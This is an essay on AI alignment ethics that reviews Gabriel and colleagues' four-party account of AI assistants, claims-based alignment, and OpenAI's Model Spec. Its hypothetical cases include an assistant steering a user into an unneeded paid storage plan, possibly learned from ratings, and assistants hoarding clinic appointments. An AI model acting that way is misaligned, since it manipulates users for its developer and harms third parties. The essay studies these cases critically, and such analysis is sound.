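Gabriel and colleagues deliberately leave two combinations off the list. In the first, an assistant with strong privacy protections may favour the user at the developer's expense by withholding valuable data. That could make the product unprofitable, but they don't think it necessarily makes the assistant misaligned. In the second, a user may frustrate the assistant's goal, which they consider morally unimportant as long as nobody else suffers and the assistant has no moral standing. They assume it has none, and the list would need another entry if that assumption turned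 out to be false.

The map also has no separate place for a company that deploys a system someone else built. In November 2022, an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and in February 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the offer. The *Nature* comment uses the case to show that companies can be liable for what their agents do. An airline that buys a chatbot pays for the chatbot's mistakes, though it is neither the developer nor, in the ordinary sense, the user. When Weidinger and colleagues assigned responsibility for testing, they distinguished the company that builds a model from the one that turns it into a product, and the same distinction would help here.

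### A storage plan that Dana doesn't need

Suppose Dana's phone is full and she asks her assistant to make room for new photos. It could delete 30 gigabytes of duplicates, but its maker designed it to recommend the company's storage plan instead. She signs up for £8 a month.

The system does what its designer intended, so it is not misspecified under the 2021 definition. Under the four-party account, however, the assistant has favoured the developer at the user's expense. In the report's most important revision of the earlier work, Gabriel and colleagues allow that the designer's intention may itself be at fault. Kenton and colleagues had used that intention as the standard for detecting an error.

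The diagnosis depends on the details. If nobody planned the sales pitch and the assistant learned it because users with large storage plans tended to give better ratings, the assistant is pursuing its training objective at Dana's expense. Engineers could fix that by changing the reward, but if the company wants the sales, they would have to persuade the company. If every assistant recommended only its maker's services, better and cheaper rivals might close, which would also harm people who had never used an assistant.

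Suppose instead that the assistant deletes the duplicates, then mentions a paid plan for people with larger collections. Dana loses a few seconds and the company gets a fair chance of a sale. Few people would call that disproportionate. But if the subscriptions pay for a free version that poorer people rely on, Dana's £96 a year does some good, even though nobody asked her whether she wanted to contribute.

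Gabriel and colleagues think intuition is often enough to spot a disproportionate result. For harder cases, they refer to principles from fair public deliberation, including ideas about justice and rights. "Disproportionate" is therefore not fully defined until somebody supplies those principles, and two people who accept the four-party account could still disagree about the free version.

Dana would also struggle to find out what had happened. LaCroix takes from economics three gaps in information that can harm someone who delegates a task, and all three apply to Dana. She can't see whether the assistant considered the duplicates (moral hazard). When she chose the assistant, she couldn't have told how it would behave (adverse selection). Even if she suspects the truth, she may be unable to prove it to a court or regulator (non-verifiability). A rule against self-serving recommendations would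 do little for her unless outsiders could inspect a record of the options the assistant had considered. The *Nature* comment recommends logging agents' actions and giving people a way to get redress.

### Beyond helpful, honest and harmless

The report reuses much of the group's earlier work. It starts from Gabriel's six targets and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough. It sorts evaluations into the same layers that Weidinger and colleagues used, from the model to its users to society. Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, it questions whether removing every harm is the same as achieving something good, so an assistant that avoids all eight failures may still fall short.

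The 2024 report's main target is a newer standard, proposed in 2021 by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers adopted it widely, and Gabriel and colleagues agree that it has worked well for chatbots. But they doubt that it will be enough for systems that act in the world on behalf of people with competing interests.

Some conflicts arise within one person, who may want both to work through the night before a deadline and to stay healthy. Askell and colleagues held that alignment should promote human interests. On many accounts of well-being, those interests include several goods, so an assistant told to be helpful still needs to know which to put first.

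Other conflicts arise between people. Suppose a colleague asks his assistant why Priya missed a meeting, and the assistant has seen in a shared calendar that she was at a fertility clinic. An honest answer would help him but disclose her medical visit. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that it is always appropriate to weigh one person's interests against another's, such as his curiosity against her embarrassment. If Priya has a right to privacy, his interest in knowing doesn't count against it, however strong it is.

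The report also objects to treating honesty as valuable only because it helps people and prevents harm. Truth, justice, compassion and beauty may matter for their own sake, and a standard based entirely on human interests has trouble accounting for animals and the environment. Defenders of the formula can reply that a broad enough idea of human interests covers most of these concerns, and the report partly concedes this.

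The report is more cautious about well-being than Gabriel was in 2020, when he thought people disagreed about it only within fairly narrow limits. Its chapter on the subject sets out three competing theories. Under hedonism, well-being depends only on pleasure and pain. Under desire theories, it depends on whether people get what they want, or what they would want if well informed. Under objective list theories, it depends on goods such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not the person cares about them.

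The same assistant could benefit someone according to one of these theories and harm him according to another. For example, introducing a contented recluse to his neighbours might lower his pleasure and frustrate his desires, yet improve his life by the standard of an objective list. The chapter doesn't choose between the theories, but it asks developers to disclose the assumptions about well-being built into their assistants. It also takes no position on whether assistants should raise people's well-being or merely avoid lowering it.

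### Attachment and trust

The 2022 paper on conversation looked at individual utterances and said that chatbots should be wary of claiming feelings. In the 2024 report, Gabriel and colleagues consider what happens when someone talks to the same system for years. They argue that relationships with assistants should benefit people, preserve their autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence.

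The danger was already visible in 2023, when the company behind the companion chatbot Replika added safeguards against erotic role-play and changed the underlying language model. Many users were reportedly devastated, and one compared the change to a partner being "lobotomized". According to the *Nature* comment, agents that can take actions may deepen users' emotional attachments because they can buy birthday presents or attend a graduation through someone's smart glasses.

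According to the comment, these relationships should benefit the user, respect autonomy, show appropriate care and support a flourishing life. Care means attending to someone's needs over a long period, so a good rating at the end of each chat isn't enough. To support flourishing, the agent should complement human relationships rather than replace them.

Autonomy is harder to apply. Under the comment's account of autonomy, users should keep meaningful control over how intense the relationship becomes, and agents should avoid encouraging excessive dependence. Someone may use that control to ask for a companion that is always available and never disagrees. Refusing protects them from dependence but overrides their choice. A developer could compromise by offering the companion with a daily limit that the user can change only after a week's delay, but the developer would still be deciding what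 is good for the user without being asked.

Trust is complicated too, because every relationship with an AI system involves a third party, the developer. Unlike a friend, the system can be discontinued for commercial reasons. In Ted Chiang's story *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, people become devoted to childlike digital beings and make painful sacrifices to keep them running after the company withdraws support. The comment recommends that developers tell users how long a product is likely to last, let them take their data elsewhere and accept a duty of care towards people who have invested in it emotionally or financially.

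In a paper listed on PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page, Keeling and three colleagues have since proposed that agents should make their engagement conditional on users behaving appropriately. An agent might respond to inappropriate behaviour by becoming more distant, discouraging it or ending the conversation. They justify this by the interests of users and society, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether the agent can be hurt.

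### Many assistants at once

An assistant can serve its user perfectly and still help make everyone worse off. Suppose 200 patients each need an appointment at a clinic with 250 free slots, and each patient's assistant tries to reserve three in case one becomes inconvenient. The first 83 patients get three slots each, the next patient gets the last one, and the other 116 get none. If all the assistants followed a rule of reserving one slot each, every patient would be seen and 50 slots would remain.

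This resembles Critch's argument that aligning each system with its owner isn't enough. Gabriel and colleagues discuss such collective action problems, but they also think assistants may find agreements that people would miss. For example, the patients' assistants could swap reservations in seconds so that patients who work mornings get the afternoon slots.

The clinic would still need someone to set the rule and catch assistants that break it. The *Nature* comment suggests common technical standards, industry-wide incident reporting, safety certificates, and perhaps regulatory agents that monitor other agents. It also recommends randomised trials of the effects of long-term use on people, because dependence that takes a year to form wouldn't show up in an afternoon's test.

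As a starting point for oversight, the comment proposes that an agent shouldn't do anything that would be illegal for its user. This would rule out much fraud, but it wouldn't help Dana, since recommending an unnecessary storage plan is usually legal. It also doesn't deal well with scale. A tenant may lawfully send a housing office ten complaints, but if an agent sends ten thousand, the office will be unable to answer anyone, even though each complaint may be lawful.

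### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Under the four-party account, an assistant should treat competing claims proportionately. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) offer a general argument for this approach in *A Matter of Principle?*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*. They compare it with two popular alternatives, aligning AI with human intentions and aligning it with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and find the same faults in both.

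AI systems work in many domains and affect many parties at once, and one fault of both answers is that they give too little guidance when those parties want different things. For example, if the colleague's assistant is told to carry out his intentions, it still has no guidance on what it owes Priya.

The deeper fault is a lack of justification. Even if a developer could show that following users' intentions produces good results on the whole, Priya could still ask why a system that affects her should operate on terms nobody has justified to her. Gabriel and Keeling think that alignment has to be justifiable to people in her position, and that in a society where people hold different values, the justification can't depend on a moral outlook that she reasonably rejects. They conclude that AI should align with principles that result from fair processes.

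The conclusion is close to Gabriel's in 2020, but the argument for it has changed. The earlier paper started from the danger of imposing one moral theory on everyone, while the later one starts from what a system owes to each person it affects. The later argument therefore also counts against a developer who has no moral theory and merely wants to please customers. Gabriel and Keeling add that their account explains why people object to some systems that work as intended, such as Dana's assistant.

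They also softened one of their claims. They said in an early abstract that their approach could generate a "complete" set of principles that vary with context. When Gabriel presented the argument at Oxford in January 2025, he called the set only "fuller". The change was wise, because no finite set of principles is likely to anticipate every dispute.

Gabriel developed the idea further with Matija Franklin in a comment on resource-rational contractualism. In this framework, an AI system can't bring everyone together before each decision, so it uses shortcuts to approximate the agreement people would reach if they had time to negotiate. Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. Impartiality matters because an agreement between a landlord and a desperate tenant may only reflect their unequal bargaining power.

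### Objections to the claims account

Defenders of intent alignment can say that Gabriel and Keeling criticise it for failing to do something it was never meant to do. Christiano had deliberately left open what operators should want. A fair process for choosing principles is of little use if nobody can build a system that tries to follow them. This defence works for intent alignment as a research target, but not for a company that releases a product and treats the user's intentions as all it has to respect.

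Another worry is that a fair process may not end in agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who defend a similar contractualist view, reply that people can change which agreements are feasible, and that there is reason to hope they will negotiate at least to avoid the worst outcomes. People who can't agree on what an assistant should say about religion may still agree that it shouldn't help anyone make a bomb. A society would still need something like a vote or a court to settle many ordinary disputes.

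Even people who agree on a procedure may disagree about how much each claim should count. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, an abstract for a talk that takes Gabriel's 2020 paper as its starting point, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two people need the same flat, and one has a slightly stronger claim. Giving her the flat seems fair enough, but if every landlord in the city uses the same system, the other person will lose by the same small margin each time and end up with nowhere to live.

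The talk's title recommends adding randomness. A lottery weighted by need, say 55 to 45, would give the second person a real chance at each flat. It would also sometimes give a flat to the person who needed it less, which is hard to explain to the person who needed it more. Gabriel and Keeling's account could accommodate a weighted lottery if a fair process endorsed one. But its participants would already need some idea of how strong each claim was, so the process alone can't settle how to allocate the flats.

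*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) challenges the emphasis on public input, arguing that researchers should think less about how people can help train AI and more about how AI can be accountable to those it affects. Unelected officials regularly make controversial decisions about public health, and people usually have good reason to accept these decisions because voters have indirect control over the officials' institutions and the officials can give reasons that people can contest.

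On this view, an applicant rejected by a benefits system needs an explanation and a way to appeal more than she needs to have filled in a survey about the system's values. She may well want both. Appeals come too late for some harms, and they require a standard that somebody has to choose. But the objection identifies a weakness in relying on process, because a rule that everyone helped to write can still lead to the wrong decision in her case. LaCroix similarly argues that affected communities must be able to contest and reshape decisions after a system is in use.

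Finally, some of those with claims can't take part in any process. Gabriel and colleagues note that "society" may include animals and future generations, but leave their claims for later work. Someone else will have to speak for them, and Mohamed and colleagues had already warned that speaking for others easily goes wrong.

### Evidence of influence on practice

Keeling and his colleagues have tried to change how engineers work as well as what philosophers think. In a 2023 paper listed on PhilPeople, they describe a "moral imagination" method for helping product teams notice the limits of their own perspective, and report running more than 50 workshops with teams across Google over two years. This is good evidence that they had access to the teams, but we would need to know which decisions the teams made differently afterwards to show an effect on products.

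Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework the year after the report on assistants, but the timing doesn't show that the report led to the change. Several of the report's contributors study manipulation and may have influenced the decision. The company also had other reasons to act by then, including growing public evidence of how persuasive language models could be.

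OpenAI's Model Spec settles the same competing claims differently. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, describes the Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. The Spec centres on a "chain of command" that determines whose instructions apply. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of developers who build on its models, then the user's.

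A chain of command ranks people who give instructions. Priya gives none, so she has no place in it, and the document has to protect her by limiting what others may ask for. Gabriel and Keeling count her as a party from the start. An assistant should often do the same thing under both approaches, but the reason given to her would be different.

OpenAI also addresses the problem of Dana's storage plan. It commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't help the user. It promises never to use hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to deliberately compromise a model's objectivity. These commitments are more definite than a ban on "disproportionate" favour, and a journalist could hold the company to them. But the promise about hidden instructions covers only OpenAI's own products, so it wouldn't stop a phone maker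 that built Dana's assistant on an OpenAI model from adding a sales pitch.

OpenAI gives the Model Spec a broader purpose than settling such conflicts. It wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and calls this a core reason for having the document. The preamble is supposed to help when it is unclear how a rule applies.

Letting people help shape AI sounds like the fair public deliberation that Gabriel and colleagues recommend. But people were calling for public participation in technology long before either document, so the similarity isn't evidence that OpenAI took the idea from them. Gabriel and Keeling would also want the principles to come from a fair process, whereas OpenAI consults the public but decides for itself what to change. An advantage of OpenAI's approach is that engineers can use the document now, while a public process may take years.

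### Ethicists on the company's payroll

Of the report's 57 contributors, 52 held positions at Google DeepMind, Google Research or Jigsaw, another part of Google. All four people who wrote the *Nature* comment also held positions at Google, one as a visiting academic. But in the four-party account, the developer is one of the parties whose claims need judging. If its employees decide what counts as proportionate, the developer comes close to judging its own claims.

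Gabriel and colleagues write that developers have commercial objectives that may lead them to keep users engaged or dependent, and that the principles used in training are often opaque and partly the result of private decisions. They also expect people to keep asking developers, "Who gave you the right to decide?" This frankness about developers in general doesn't show that contributors were free to criticise their own employer's products, and readers can't tell from the text what they left out.

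*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* discusses a proposal, made in an open letter, that philosophy journals require contributors to disclose ties to industry, as some already do. The concern is that commercial interests could distort philosophical debate. The post gives the example of tobacco companies, which funded studies that played down the risks of smoking. Disclosure would take little effort and would help readers, but its effect here is limited because Gabriel and Keeling's employer is already public. The greater risk may be in which questions company philosophers choose to study, which a declaration can't reveal.

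A company may also fail to keep to its principles when doing so is expensive. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying from the inside to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. By his account, senior managers insisted that the company wouldn't give way, and nobody evaluated a framework he had proposed. Google then signed quietly, while DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, maintained that its AI principles hadn't changed.

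Turner's complaint is one side of a contract dispute and does not concern how an assistant treats its user. It is still relevant to the theory because he objects to building such a powerful technology on personal trust. Even if a fair process produced excellent principles and Google adopted them, Dana and Priya would still depend on the company's goodwill unless someone outside it could enforce the principles.
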